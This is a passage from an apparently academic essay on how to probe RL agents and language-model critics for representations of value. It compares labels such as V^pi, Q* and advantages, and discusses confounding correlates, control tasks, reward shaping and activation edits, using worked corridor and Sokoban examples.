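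An actor can also use advantages, because it has to compare moves to choose between them, and the value common to all of them cancels out. This is a reason to look for advantages even in an agent without a critic. Pan and Schölkopf offer further support. They describe the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return, and they cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues showing that, under mild assumptions, the advantage changes less than Q does when the policy changes.

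The opening principle is sound for claims based only on behaviour, but it is too strict when the experimenter knows the training reward. V^pi is then a definite function, and the network may well have learned it during training. The point about the actor is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that always takes the best action needs only the order of the actions, not the sizes of their advantages. A network might also compare two moves by estimating the value of the position after each, in which case it would compute state values.

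### Difficulties with advantages

Advantages still depend on the scale of the reward. Refitting a linear probe adjusts for that scale within one agent, but comparing the size of advantages between agents is meaningful only if their rewards share a unit.

Other reward changes that preserve the best policy, such as penalties for moving left, cause a more serious problem. A penalty of 5 for moving left in square 1 alone lowers that move's advantage from -0.81 to -5.81, which turns the mildest mistake in the corridor into the worst. A probe's labels for the bad moves therefore depend on which of these rewards we use, and we cannot determine which to use from an optimal agent's choices.

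Graded choices would settle the question if trained agents followed one of the two models exactly, but there is little reason to expect that. Skalse and Abate call the standard models misspecified in most applications of inverse reinforcement learning, where the behaviour usually comes from people. Trained networks depart from the models for other reasons. Without an entropy bonus, making the best action more probable always raises the expected return, so longer training can keep widening the gaps between log-probabilities while the optimal advantages stay the same. The size of these gaps then depends partly on how long training lasted.

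This is a problem for inferring advantages from the action probabilities, but not for the label itself, because A^pi is well defined for any policy, good or bad, once the training reward is given. A researcher with a simulator can estimate it by returning to the same state, trying each action, letting the agent play on, and comparing the average returns.

These comparisons can require many episodes because advantages are often small beside the differences in value between states. With gamma at 0.97, wasting two steps reduces the value of a distant reward by about 6%, while the value of a Sokoban board can range from a full bonus to nothing but penalties. If returns have a standard deviation of 2 and two moves differ by 0.1 in expected return, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes 3,200 episodes per move. One episode per move is enough if the environment and the policy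 are both deterministic. Pan and Schölkopf's method avoids the restarts by fitting advantages, values and luck to recorded episodes, but it has a unique solution only if the recorded behaviour covers every possible transition.

The difference in size also makes scores on Q misleading. Suppose V has a variance of 4 across states, and the advantages of actions drawn from the policy have a variance of 0.04. A probe that predicts V perfectly and ignores the action would then have an R-squared of 0.99 on Q. Anyone who claims to have decoded action values should report the score on the advantages separately. They should also include actions that the agent rarely takes, because the actions an optimal agent takes all have an advantage of zero.

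Even a good score on advantages may show very little. An actor's last layer usually feeds a linear function whose outputs set the action probabilities. If the policy is exactly soft-optimal, differences between these outputs are differences between soft advantages divided by tau, so a linear probe at that layer can succeed by copying the output weights. A fair test is whether the activations predict advantages better than the log-probabilities alone do. In Sokoban, an agent might give two bad moves the same tiny probability, although one wastes a step and the other makes the level unsolvable. If a probe distinguished them, the activations would contain information about consequences that the policy's output doesn't.

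Without such a test, a network that has never received a reward could pass. Suppose we train a second network to copy the action probabilities of a maximum-entropy agent. If it copies them well, we can read the agent's soft advantages from the second network's outputs as easily as from the agent's own, even if nothing inside the second network estimates a return.

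## Which value function training puts into a network

The training reward determines V^pi, but whether training pushed a given network to compute V^pi depends on the network's loss, the error measure that training reduces. Different parts of an agent have different losses.

### Critics

A critic's loss is usually the squared difference between its prediction and the return that followed. If a state leads to a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, predicting 5 gives an average loss of 25 and predicting 10 gives an average loss of 50. The prediction that minimizes the average loss is the mean return under the agent's own policy, which is V^pi for the training reward and discount. V^pi is therefore the natural label for a probe trained on a critic.

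The training targets often consist only partly of observed returns. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, usually replaces some of the later rewards with the critic's own earlier estimates, which reduces noise but brings old errors into the target. Those estimates were also made when the policy was different. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) notes that earlier policies still influence a value estimate after the policy has changed, possibly unpredictably.

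In practice, critics can be far from V^pi. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. On held-out data, the critics matched their training targets closely but were off from the true values by about 50%. One likely reason is that the targets contain the critic's earlier estimates, so the two can agree while both are wrong. The critics were still useful, since agents with one collected almost ten times as much reward as agents without. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also reports that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit the actual returns poorly.

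Work on language models gives a better idea of where the errors lie. When a model solves a maths problem step by step, the state is the text so far, and the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. V^pi is then the model's probability of finishing correctly, which a researcher can estimate by having the model complete the same text many times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, sampled 256 completions per reasoning step for DeepSeekMath 7B. Their critics scored well on the usual measure, with an explained variance (a close relative of R-squared) of 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks. But when they sampled five possible next steps from one state, the critic gave the best step the highest value about as often as chance for most of training.

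These results are compatible if most of the variance lies between easy and hard problems. A critic can then score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, without detecting which step helped. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At the end of a solution, an ordinary PPO critic ranked successful attempts above failed ones in about 78% of pairs. It scored only about 15% at picking the best of several states for the same problem, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) found the pattern outside language too. In a trading game with a known solution, critics could distinguish generally better states from worse ones but couldn't reliably rank two nearby actions.

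Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call one form of this failure value flattening: the estimated probability of success jumps within a response while the critic's prediction barely moves. They trace it partly to the loss. With one reward R at the end and no discounting, every position in a response has the same target, and the loss splits into

average of (v_t - R)^2 = (mean of v - R)^2 + variance of v within the response

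where v_t is the prediction at position t. Suppose a response succeeds, so that R is 1. Predictions of 0.2 and then 0.8 have a loss of 0.34, whereas 0.5 at both positions has a loss of 0.25, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were the true probabilities. Averaged over enough responses, the true probabilities still minimise the loss, so the ideal critic is unchanged. The flattening concerns what training reaches with limited data and a limited network.

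Li and colleagues also kept the return targets the same but applied the loss at only a few well-separated positions in each response. The critic's error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the response, and the model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. Two critics trained on the same kind of target can evidently learn rather different functions.

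The critic's output and V^pi are therefore separate labels for a probe. If a probe predicts the critic's output well, earlier layers contain the critic's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. To support a claim about V^pi, the probe must be tested against returns averaged over many rollouts (fresh runs of the policy from the same state). Predicting those averages better than the critic does would suggest that the activations contain information the critic's output leaves out, unless the probe learned to evaluate states itself.

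Some critics estimate the difference in value between two states instead of the value of one. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses such a critic in PPO in place of the usual one, and reports higher scores than ordinary PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games. Adding a constant to V^pi in every state would not change this critic's ideal output, so the probe's label should also be a difference in value between two states.

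### Q-networks

Q-learning trains a network on a different target:

r + gamma x (the highest Q(s',a') over the actions a' in the next state)

This is the Bellman equation for the best possible policy, so a network that satisfied it everywhere would hold Q*, the action values under optimal play, even if the behaviour that produced the data was not optimal. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the corridor moves right 90% of the time and explores by moving left the other 10%. The target for moving right from square 2 is 0.9 x 10 = 9, because the formula uses the value of the best move in square 3. The agent's actual returns after that move average only about 8.8, because it sometimes turns back. A probe fitted to those returns would target a different function from the one in the network's loss.

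Q-networks also don't match the value function they are trained to estimate, because their training target uses the highest estimated action value. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network's estimates are independently 9 or 11 with equal chance, the higher estimate averages 10.5. The target would be too high even though neither estimate is biased.

Some networks that output action values are trained by methods other than Q-learning. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes a common design in which the critic learns the action values of the current policy from stored experience, and the actor then moves towards the actions with the highest estimates. The label for this critic is Q^pi, although the stored data may come from older policies.

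### Policies without a critic

Fox and Loewenstein base their claim that REINFORCE needs value estimates for learning on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase the expected return:

average over states and actions of Q^pi(s,a) x gradient of log pi(a|s)

The gradient of log pi(a|s) is the change in weights that makes action a more probable, and Q^pi scales that change. REINFORCE uses the observed return in place of Q^pi. Fox and Loewenstein stress that the immediate reward is not an adequate substitute. In the corridor, moving right from squares 1 and 2 earns no immediate reward, so an algorithm that used only immediate rewards would never learn to move right there. The exception is a bandit problem, where each choice ends the episode, so the expected reward is the value. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that the popularity of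 bandit tasks in behavioural experiments may have hidden policy-gradient learning's dependence on value.

The trained policy doesn't use these estimates when it acts, but Fox and Loewenstein count them as part of the agent, which they take to be the whole learning algorithm and not just the policy network. That seems right for a model of an animal, which learns and acts with the same brain. But someone probing a finished network has only the network, so the argument gives them no reason to expect a stored value. Fox and Loewenstein also mention versions that never represent value directly but keep a running trace of the states and actions visited, from which one could compute value by a further transformation.

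The theorem also shows that subtracting any function of the state from Q^pi leaves the average update unchanged, which is why PPO can use advantages. Two agents with exact critics, one with a shaped reward and one without, would therefore make the same average policy updates even though their critics represented different functions.

Many language models are now trained without a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe two such methods, GRPO and RLOO, which sample several answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the average. That average estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything. Neither method gives the network a target for the value of a partial answer.

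### Shared and separate networks

Many actors train alongside a critic, and it matters whether the two share layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the critic needs information the actor doesn't need. They give an example from Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark, which generates a new level from each random seed. Two levels open with essentially the same scene, and the correct move in both is to go right. An agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 at the goal, so with gamma at 0.99, for example, the opening positions would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. Since the screen doesn't show how long the level is, a critic can predict the difference only by recognising the level, perhaps from the colour of the background.

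A PPO agent whose policy and value function shared layers seemed to have memorised level lengths when trained on 200 levels, because its value estimate rose almost linearly as it approached the goal. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such linear rise. It predicted value less accurately but played unfamiliar levels better. So when the policy and value function share a network, an agent with a better policy can score lower on a value probe.

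Raileanu and Fergus moved the critic to its own network and trained the actor to predict advantages as well as choose actions. This agent scored 62% higher than ordinary PPO on unfamiliar levels. A version whose actor predicted values instead did worse on the four games they compared, which fits their view that value targets encourage memorising.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what information each network holds in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with shared or separate networks, and recorded activations at the end of training. They estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whether or not the relation is linear. The table gives the changes for PPO when the actor and critic have separate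 networks.

| Information in the activations | Change in the actor | Change in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | -20% | +35% |
| Observed return from this step on | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive steps | +23% | -48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | -96% | +324% |

The actor drops much of the information that identifies the level and nearly all the information that links one moment to the next, but keeps what is relevant to its actions. Garcin and colleagues had predicted this, using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, accept and reject. An ideal critic separates situations by their value, which depends on how many parts remain. That information is not enough to decide whether to accept the current part.

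The 37% rise in the actor's value information is harder to explain, since a separate actor has no value target. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the critic affects what the actor learns indirectly, through the advantages it helps to compute. They tested this by dividing the value information in the actor's activations by the value information in its observations. The ratio was 89% with shared networks and 90% with separate ones, so the actor had not become better at extracting value. Instead, the separate critic had influenced the policy towards situations whose observations contain more information about the return. The method sometimes underestimates the information in images, but the result suggests a useful control, which is to check how well the same label can be predicted from an actor's observations before concluding that the actor represents value.

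The evidence on performance is less consistent. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which separating the policy and value networks alone made training much worse, and they present advantage prediction as the remedy. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, separate networks improved PPO without advantage prediction, and adding it made no noticeable difference. It is unclear why the results differ.

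The policy and value networks can also share only some of their layers. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four arrangements of a 15-layer image network on Procgen. Sharing the first ten layers gave the best results on their main summary measure, ahead of both full separation and sharing only five. However, only full separation worked on Plunder, a game with a countdown bar on the screen. In the partly shared network, the policy responded to the whole bar, which is informative about value, whereas the fully separate policy responded mainly to the end of the bar. A probing study of a partly shared agent should report whether the probed layer lies before or after the split, because the critic's loss shapes the actor's layers only before the split.

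### Own policy or optimal policy

Even a researcher who picks the right label may be unable to show that it beats the alternatives. Take the corridor agent that moves right 90% of the time. Its values satisfy

V^pi(3) = 0.9 x 10 + 0.1 x 0.9 x V^pi(2)

V^pi(2) = 0.9 x 0.9 x V^pi(3) + 0.1 x 0.9 x V^pi(1)

V^pi(1) = 0.9 x 0.9 x V^pi(2) + 0.1 x 0.9 x V^pi(1)

V^pi is about 7.66, 8.61 and 9.77 for squares 1, 2 and 3, while V* is 8.1, 9 and 10. The two have a correlation above 0.999. A unit that held V* exactly would predict V^pi to within 0.04 after refitting, so a probe on these states cannot distinguish which function the unit holds.

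The agent errs equally often in every square, so its mistakes shift and stretch the values without changing their pattern much. If it instead moved left 90% of the time in square 2, V^pi would be 2.66, 2.99 and 9.27, and the R-squared between V^pi and V* would fall to about 0.81. The states that distinguish the two functions are therefore the ones the agent handles badly. In Sokoban, these are boards that a perfect player would solve but the agent would not, and a sample of mostly solved levels has few of them.

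### Other choices behind a label

Training code often processes the raw rewards before the critic receives them. Dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but clipping them can. Suppose the corridor has a second exit to the left of square 1, with a reward of 1. From square 1, the goal is worth 8.1 and the exit is worth 1. If the code clips every reward to at most 1, the goal is worth only 0.81, and the exit becomes the better choice.

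Entropy bonuses can also change the critic's target, depending on where they are added. PPO usually adds the bonus to the actor's objective, which doesn't affect the critic's target. Maximum-entropy methods add it to the reward, so the critic learns soft values that include the bonus. With a temperature of 1, the soft values in the original corridor are about 9.06, 9.49 and 10.21, all higher than V*, even though the agent often goes left. Li and colleagues note that in language models, the reward for each step may include a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The critic's target then includes future penalties and is no longer just a probability of success.

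A probe could score well even if its target values use the wrong discount. In the corridor, V* is 2.5, 5 and 10 with gamma at 0.5, and these values have an R-squared of about 0.97 with the values at 0.9. The discount matters more when rewards compete. From square 1, an immediate reward of 6 is worth less than the goal with gamma at 0.9 but more with gamma at 0.5. Value also depends on time limits. A Sokoban board that needs ten more moves is worth much less with five moves left than with fifty, and a label computed from the board alone would not reflect this.

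Some training methods compress large returns, for example by taking a square root. Suppose a state leads to a return of 100 or 0 with equal chance. The mean return is 50, but a critic trained to predict the square root of the return should output 5, the mean of 10 and 0. Squaring that output gives 25, which is half the mean return. Compression can also reverse a preference. A certain return of 36 is worse than this gamble on average, but its square root is 6, which is higher than the gamble's 5.

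The Go program AlphaGo chose its moves with a tree search guided partly by a value network, but that network had learned from games that a policy network played against itself without search. The later AlphaZero learned from games played with search. "The agent's own policy" therefore means a different player in each case, and search may easily win a position that the network alone would misplay.

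Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.7 in half the states and 0.3 in the rest. A probe that read out these probabilities perfectly would have an expected R-squared of only 0.16 against single outcomes of 0 or 1, but about 0.98 against averages of 256 rollouts per state.

The table gives a label for each kind of network that its training can justify. All of them assume the training reward and discount.

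| Network | Defensible label | Check before claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic in PPO and similar methods | V^pi, from averaged rollouts | Report the critic's own error against the same rollouts |
| Critic that compares two states | Difference in V^pi between them | Use pairs of states the probe was not fitted on |
| Critic with entropy bonuses in the reward | Soft value of the current policy | Include the bonuses at the training temperature |
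| Q-learning network | Q*, with advantages scored separately | Do not substitute returns from exploratory play |
| Actor that shares layers with a critic | V^pi in the shared layers, advantages after the split | State where the split is |
| Actor with a separate critic | Advantages under its own policy | Compare with the log-probabilities and the observations |
| Policy trained without a critic | Advantages under its own policy; V^pi only as an outside reference | As for a separate actor |
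| Value network used with search | V^pi of the player in its training games | State whether that player searched |

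## How to tell a value from a quantity that moves with it

A probe fitted to the right label can still succeed by decoding a different quantity that correlates with it. In the corridor, the negative distance to the goal correlates with V* at about 0.9995, so a linear probe for value would score almost perfectly on a network that computed only distances.

### What it takes to represent expected return

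In the weakest sense of "represent" that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A probe for value has little to discover in this sense, because a Sokoban board determines its own V*, and every layer that preserves the board therefore carries full information about V*. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) likewise argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's encoding of a sentence contains exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

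The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle be wrong about it. For expected return, they come to this:

- A probe can predict return from the activations on held-out data.
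- The network uses what the probe reads as an estimate of return, so removing it makes the behaviour worse in the way one would expect of an agent that had lost track of its prospects.
- The estimate can be wrong in a way that misleads the network. For example, a push has trapped a box, the activations still indicate a high return, and the agent keeps trying when it could have given up. Correcting the activations should make it give up.

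Harding illustrates "in the way one would expect" with a model that has to continue "the man with the children". If we remove information about singular and plural, the model should become unsure between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else. She therefore also requires that an edit barely change what probes for other properties predict.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third criterion redundant for its own account of belief. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the idea behind it, that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them. Similarly, an agent that overestimates the value of every square in the corridor by 3 makes the same moves as one with exact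 estimates.

Yetman is right that an error need not cause a failure, but the possibility of error is still useful evidence, because a representation of value is wrong in different situations from a representation of one of its correlates. If someone removes the reward from the goal, an activation that indicates "9" in square 2 is badly wrong as a value but correct as a distance. Philosophers call a version of this Fodor's disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes as the problem of how a state can have a definite content when cases of error can also cause it. Part of the paper's answer is that a representation's function also depends on the downstream systems that use it. For a probe, this means finding out whether later layers use the number as a forecast of reward or as a count of squares.

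Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas having a map of a city should explain how someone finds their way between any two points in it. The objection has some force here, because a direction in the activations that predicts return on one set of levels, with one set of rewards, is weak evidence for a representation of return in general.

### What control tasks rule out

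A control task tests whether a probe could have learned its task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for probes that predict each word's part of speech. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

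On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have memorised nearly everything. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

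To use this with an agent, a researcher has to choose what replaces the word. Giving each Sokoban board its own random value would not work if boards rarely repeat, because no probe could predict the values of new boards and every probe would look selective. The label has to belong to something that recurs, such as the level, the player's square or the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, to check whether the probe can distinguish states that are equally far along. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, and its control probes then do no better than position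 alone would allow. With returns as labels, that shuffle would keep the usual rise or fall of value over an episode but break the link between the labels and the particular episode.

A good result on a control task makes it unlikely that the probe memorised its labels, but the probe may still be reading a quantity that only correlates with value. Suppose a single unit in the corridor agent holds the distance to the goal. A probe on that unit has an R-squared of 0.999 on V*. If we reassign the three values at random, say as 9, 10 and 8.1, its R-squared drops to 0.22. The probe is highly selective even though the network has no estimate of reward. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

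*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can score above chance on a concept whose feature is missing from the representation, if the representation contains another feature correlated with that concept. When the two were uncorrelated in the data, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance. Its score rose as the correlation increased.

Researchers also dispute whether control tasks measure what they are meant to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked highly selective by other tests but scored 74% on a control task, and it questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random labels. Whatever the probe's selectivity, a control task does not test whether the agent uses the information the probe decodes.

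### The usual correlates

Every correlate needs a manipulation of its own. Those in the table change the value and hold the correlate still, or the reverse.

| Correlate | Why it moves with value | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left | Discounting and step penalties make a distant reward worth less | Keep the route and change the reward at its end |
| Progress, such as boxes placed | More progress usually means a surer finish | Compare boards with equally many boxes placed, where one bad push has made one of them unsolvable |
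| Material or score | The side that is ahead usually wins | In chess, use positions where the side with more pieces is about to be mated; in a game with points, change the points already collected and leave the future alone |
| Difficulty of the instance | Hard levels have low returns throughout | Compare states within one level, or several attempts at one problem |
| Confidence | A likely success is worth more than an unlikely one | Keep the chance of success and change what success pays |
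| Action probabilities | Agents often play won positions decisively | Use won and lost positions with only one legal move |
| Time in the episode | Value often rises or falls steadily as an episode goes on | Compare different episodes at the same step, or start episodes from the middle |

A probe meant to read value may instead track the points already collected. Return counts only the reward still to come, so a readout that rises when the experimenter changes only the scoreboard is tracking the score. Time can also be a confound, because any two quantities that drift slowly over an episode will correlate. Recordings from neurons have the same problem.

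The difficulty of a question can account for most of a probe's success. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether a model's answer was correct beat the best baseline built from features of the prompt, including the question's category, by only 2.4 percentage points. The paper remarks that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions to a baseline that included difficulty, but still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The comparison within a question is more informative because the question's difficulty cannot explain the result.

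When value is just the probability of success, as it typically is for language models trained on maths problems, confidence in succeeding is an estimate of value. The two differ when some successes earn larger rewards than others. A 90% chance of a reward of 2 has a value of 1.8, and a 30% chance of a reward of 10 has a value of 3, so a readout of value should rank the second higher, while a readout of confidence should rank the first higher.

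A researcher who can measure a correlate but can't manipulate it can use the statistical method from *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures how much usable information the activations add to a baseline. Here, the researcher would fit one probe on the correlate alone and another on the correlate and the activations together, then report how much better the second performs. This method needs data in which value and the correlate differ. In the original corridor, distance explains 99.9% of the variance in V*, so even a perfect representation of value would add almost nothing.

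### The corridor with two rewards

Suppose a light in the corridor is green when the reward at the goal is 10 and red when it is 5, and the agent trains on both kinds of episode. The distances are the same in both, but V* is 4.05, 4.5 and 5 in red episodes.

| Square | Minus distance | V* with green light | V* with red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -3 | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| 2 | -2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | -1 | 10 | 5 |

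Across the six situations, weighted equally, the correlation between negative distance and V* falls from 0.9995 to about 0.25. A probe that can read only the distance now has an R-squared of 0.06 for predicting V*.

This rules out a network that represents only the distance, but not one that represents the distance and the colour of the light separately. A linear probe can fit V* with a weighted sum of the two, giving an R-squared of 0.993. Only the small remaining error can distinguish such a network from one that represents value, because value is the reward multiplied by the discount and a linear probe can only add. From square 1 to square 3, V* rises by 1.9 under the green light and by 0.95 under the red one, while the best sum of distance and colour must rise by 1.425 under both.

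To distinguish a network that represents value from one that represents only distance and colour, we could test the probe on a combination of square and light that it wasn't fitted on. For example, we could fit it on all three squares with the green light and on square 1 with the red, then test it on square 3 with the red. If the network represents only distance and colour, the probe predicts 4.05 + 1.9 = 5.95. If the network has a unit for value and the probe relies on it, the probe predicts 5.

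Another option is to fit the probe only in green episodes, freeze it, and apply it in red ones. Its output should halve if it reads value and stay the same if it reads distance. An unchanged output is weaker evidence than a halved one, though. Value and distance are almost interchangeable in green episodes, so the probe may have learned to read distance even if the network also computes value.

The agent has to train with the light to learn that red means a smaller reward. Even then, an actor with its own network can ignore the light, because the best move is always to the right. A critic needs the light to predict returns accurately, since the returns change with it.

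### Changing the transitions, the discount or the policy

Rewards are the easiest thing to vary, but value also depends on how the environment responds to actions. Suppose that in some episodes a slippery floor makes half of all moves to the right fail. V* is then about 6.1, 7.4 and 9.1, although the squares are as far from the goal as before. This separates value from the number of squares left, but not from the expected number of steps left, which has doubled. As with the light, the agent must have encountered the slippery floor in training, and the floor must look different, because a trained network produces the same activations for the same screen, whatever it represents.

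The discount shapes a network during training, so changing it means training a second agent. One can then fit probes to both agents, using the values under each discount as labels. If each agent represents its own value function, each label should do relatively better in the agent trained with that discount. Comparing the same label across two agents also avoids the problem of labels having different spreads. A corridor of three squares is too short for this test, because the values with gamma at 0.5 and at 0.9 are nearly interchangeable there. In a corridor of ten squares, the R-squared between them falls to about 0.75.

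Changing the policy separates V^pi from V*. Suppose an early version of the agent is the one that moves left 90% of the time in square 2, whose V^pi jumps by about 6.3 between squares 2 and 3. V* and the distances are the same as for the finished agent. If the readout has a wide gap between squares 2 and 3 in the early version and a narrow one later, it tracks V^pi rather than V*. The expected number of remaining steps also changes with the policy, so this test works best together with a change in reward.

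### Retraining with a known potential

Potential-based shaping is a better test than any change to the environment. It doesn't change the optimal policy, so a retrained agent can have the same number of steps left, chance of success and action probabilities as before. If the decoded quantity shifts by the potential Phi, those correlates can't explain the shift.

Let Phi be 3 in square 2 and 0 everywhere else. The steps to the right now give rewards of 2.7, -3 and 10, and V* becomes 8.1, 6 and 10. If a network represents the value of its training reward, the represented value should now dip in square 2. Distance, progress and confidence in reaching the goal do not dip there.

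A probe trained on one network does not carry over to a separately trained one, because the two networks arrange their activations differently. A researcher can instead freeze the probe and continue training the same agent on the shaped reward, while training a copy for just as long on the old reward to measure how far the readout drifts without the reward change. A second problem is that if a linear probe can already read the potential Phi from the network, a fresh probe can subtract it, which makes shaped and unshaped values equally decodable. Phi should therefore be something the critic can learn but a linear probe can't read from the original agent, such as a product of two features of the board. Researchers can check this in advance by probing the original agent for Phi.

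The shift from shaping should appear in the critic's output. If it doesn't, the critic has not learned its new task. We should expect no shift in an actor trained without a critic, because shaping leaves its average update unchanged. If a "value" decoded from such an actor does not change under shaping, it is tied to the behaviour or the layout of the task, not to the reward used in training.

Shaping can also change how fast an agent learns, so the two agents may end up with different policies. Their behaviour needs comparing before anyone attributes a difference in the readout to Phi.

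### Why edits to state value are hard to interpret

The tests so far examine what information the activations carry. Editing the activations along the probe's direction tests whether the network uses that information. For most features, a large effect on behaviour is evidence that the probe found its target, but for state value it can be evidence against this.

In square 2, the optimal action values are 9 for moving right and 7.29 for moving left. Raising the state's value by 5 raises them to 14 and 12.29. This changes neither the best move nor the probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each move. An edit that changes only the state value may therefore leave the current action unchanged. If the edit makes the agent turn around, then probably either the edited direction encodes something about the actions, such as which way the goal lies, or the edit pushed the activations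 outside their normal range.

The move would also stay the same if the network ignored the direction altogether. If the agent has a critic in the same network, the experimenter can check whether the critic's output rises by 5 while the move stays the same. Without a critic, the experimenter has to find situations where the network compares states, or compares a state with something outside it.

Look-ahead is one such situation. An agent in square 2 that evaluates the squares on either side compares 0.9 x 8.1 = 7.29 with 0.9 x 10 = 9. Raising its estimate for square 1 from 8.1 to anything above 10 should make it move left, while raising both estimates equally should not change its choice. The edit therefore has to change the network's evaluation of one future position without changing the others, which requires knowing where the network computes that evaluation.

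A choice to quit is easier to set up. Suppose the agent has trained with a button that ends the episode and gives a reward of 8.5. The value of walking on is 8.1 in square 1, 9 in square 2 and 10 in square 3, so the agent should press the button only in square 1. Lowering its estimate of walking on by 1 gives 7.1, 8 and 9, so it should now quit in squares 1 and 2 but not in square 3. A general urge to stop would not produce that boundary. The edit must leave the button's value unchanged, because lowering both values by 1 would again have no effect on the agent's choices.

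Training also compares the values of states. Moving right from square 2 normally gives a prediction error of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. If we add 2 to the critic's value for square 3 during training, the same move is 1.8 better than predicted, and the algorithm makes it more probable. Editing a state's value can therefore greatly change what an agent would learn next without changing how the finished agent moves.

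*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found that pushing a language model's activations towards "high value" made it less likely to backtrack while solving maths problems, and pushing them the other way made it more likely to. Raising the value of one option in a user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Changing a state value would have roughly these effects, but so would changing the model's confidence, since the experiment didn't vary what success was worth.

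An edit meant to change the current action should target the difference between action values. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Represented but Not Used* with language models that move through a grid, and edits along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Edits learned from how activations change when a cell switches from free to blocked worked more consistently. But those edits are harder to interpret, because blocking a cell changes the map as well as the values, and the model may have responded to the obstacle rather than to the change in values.

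One useful control is to fit a second probe to the suspected correlate, such as distance, and make an edit of the same size along its direction. If the edit for distance changes quitting as much as the edit for value, the experiment has not separated the two. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly uses deliberately misaligned probes to expose accurate probes that rely on spurious features. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting the value direction can also mislead, because the network may not depend on that one direction. If a new probe can still recover the value after the deletion, unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the agent does not use the value.

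| Reading of the probe | Results that count for it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State value under the training reward | The readout halves when the goal pays half, and shifts by Phi after shaping; edits move the point of quitting | The readout ignores the size of the reward |
| Distance or steps left | The readout is the same for a reward of 10 and of 5 | The readout changes with the reward on an unchanged route |
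| Confidence in success | The readout follows the chance of success, whatever success pays | The readout ranks a long shot at a large reward above a likely small one |
| Preference between actions | Edits change the current move; shaping makes no difference | The readout separates won from lost positions with a single legal move |
| Information the network does not use | Edits that clearly change the readout alter neither the critic's output nor quitting nor look-ahead | Edits have the predicted effect, and equal edits for correlates do not |

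The last reading is the hardest to establish, because later layers can compensate for an edit, and a single probe may miss the form in which the network uses the information. Harding therefore recommends repeating edits with many different probes. She also suggests experimenting on inputs where the correlated properties don't vary together, as in the corridor with two lights. Sometimes no such inputs exist and the network can't be retrained. If one property also can't be edited without the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents.

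## The dispute over value neurons in the brain

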